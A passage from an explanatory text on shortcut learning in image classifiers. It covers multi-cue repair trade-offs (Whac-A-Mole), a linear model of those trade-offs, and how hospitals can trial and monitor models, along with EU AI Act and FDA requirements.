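Most of these experiments involved a single known cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created pictures with two cues. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when one or both cues became misleading.

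| Repair, and the cue labels it used | Background misleading | Second object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, second object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| DFR, background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO, both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Each repair that used labels for only one cue reduced the damage from that cue but increased the damage from the other. Using labels for both cues largely solved the problem, but these labels are expensive to collect, and balancing the groups gets harder as their number grows. When Li and colleagues discarded pictures until all eight groups were the same size, accuracy under the original conditions fell from 97.6% to 71.1%.

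Methods that guess the cue labels had similar trouble. They typically use an early version of the network to find examples that contradict its shortcut. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so repairs based on its errors reduced its reliance on the background but not on the second object. After two passes, it relied on both about equally, and the same repairs increased its reliance on the background.

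Ordinary photographs also provide some evidence. Li and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the test pictures reduced a standard network's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 30 points. With training designed to reduce reliance on texture, the gain on cartons was 36 points. The test included only 50 carton pictures, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

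Such a trade-off can arise in Alavi's linear model. Suppose the intended cue adds 3 to the score for the right answer. The background adds 4 if it is helpful and subtracts 4 if misleading, and the second object adds or subtracts 2. The model is right when the total is positive.

| Background | Second object | Original score | Without the second object | Without the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
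| Helpful | Helpful | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Misleading | Helpful | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Removing the weaker shortcut makes the model start to fail on pictures where only the background is misleading. This happens because the model has lost the cue that offset the misleading background, not because it relies on the background more than before. Removing the stronger shortcut instead makes the model correct in every group, even though the weaker one remains. In general, the model is correct in every group once the intended cue outweighs all the remaining shortcut cues combined. Alavi proved that, in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms some groups.

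Experiments mostly supported this. In the bird pictures with watermarks, randomising the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. In a version of the cat and dog task with eight shortcut cues, randomising four of them reduced accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. One prediction failed, because some groups expected to be unaffected also lost accuracy. The intended cue in those groups was sometimes unclear, and a helpful shortcut had been leading the model to the right answer.

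Repeating only the test that exposed the original shortcut is therefore not enough. According to the 2024 survey, evaluations of repairs mainly check that a model avoids the known shortcut, and removing that shortcut can push a model towards others that nobody has identified. Worst-group accuracy alone can also hide the damage, as it did in the bird pictures. Testers should rerun all the stress tests and report results for every group. They also need new cases, since the developers probably used the old ones to choose between repairs.

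### Trials and monitoring

A model that passes these tests can still fail at a hospital whose patients, machines or practices differ from those in the tests. Before using the model, the hospital can run it on its own past cases and compare the results across scanners, departments and patient groups. This takes little time, but old records may not match the data the model would receive in daily use.

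The next step is silent running, in which the model scores live cases but nobody acts on the scores. This can expose problems such as missing inputs, a new camera or records that arrive too late. It also gives the clearest evidence of whether warnings come before staff suspect the illness, where Epic's first sepsis model was weak. Once staff see the alerts, the alerts affect which tests they order and whom they treat, so outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the model.

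Once the model is in use, the hospital can monitor inputs and outcomes. Input checks are quick because they don't require confirmed diagnoses. They can track how many images come from each scanner, how often a known cue appears, and how often the model predicts "ill" in each department. Outcome checks compare the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses. They can show that a cue no longer predicts illness, even though the images look the same as before.

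Monitoring does little good unless someone has decided in advance what result will stop the system. Suppose a repaired model should catch 90% of pneumonia cases, and hospital B confirms 40 cases a month. The hospital could agree to switch the model off if it misses nine or more of those 40. A model that still catches 90% would trigger this rule in about 1.5% of months, or roughly once in five or six years. If sensitivity fell to 50%, the rule would almost certainly be triggered within a month. If it fell to 80%, the chance of triggering the rule would be only 41% in any one month, so the hospital should also look at the total over several months. The plan should name the person who can switch the model off and the procedure that staff will then use.

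### Late and missing outcomes

These calculations assume that the hospital quickly learns every patient's correct diagnosis. If diagnoses take three months to confirm and the hospital X-rays 1,000 patients a month, it will have X-rayed about 3,000 more patients before it discovers the first month's errors.

Missing outcome data can hide a failure indefinitely. Suppose doctors follow up only the patients that the mark-reading model flags. It flags all 1,000 patients from hospital A, and follow-up confirms pneumonia in 400. If the number of ill patients at hospital B then rises from 40 to 400, the model still flags the same 1,000 patients and is still right about 400 of them, so the monitoring figures do not change. But it now misses 400 ill patients instead of 40, and its true sensitivity has fallen from 91% to 50%.

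Wong and colleagues' 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model has a gap of this kind, because its definition of sepsis left out cases that staff never suspected. A hospital that monitored the model using the same definition would also miss those cases.

One remedy is to follow up a random sample of the patients the model did not flag. In the example, a sample of 100 from hospital B would contain about 4 ill patients before the change and about 40 after it. This takes staff time and may mean extra tests for healthy people, so hospitals may prefer to reserve it for departments where a missed case would do the most harm.

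### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Providers must test these systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, examine their data for possible biases, and design them to be accurate and robust throughout their life. They must also collect and analyse performance data after launch, and correct, disable or withdraw a system that does not comply. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it and stop using it, at least temporarily, if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

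As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so providers need to check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. This rule does not by itself require them to track accuracy, and a shortcut can make a device miss patients who are ill without anyone noticing or filing a report. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance of January 2025 recommends testing performance in relevant subgroups and planning how to monitor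 it once the device is in use.

Repairing an approved device can require a new FDA review. To avoid this, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application, describing which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A plan that allows retraining on new data could speed up fixing a model that relies on a shortcut, provided the plan's tests cover more than the cue that caused the failure.
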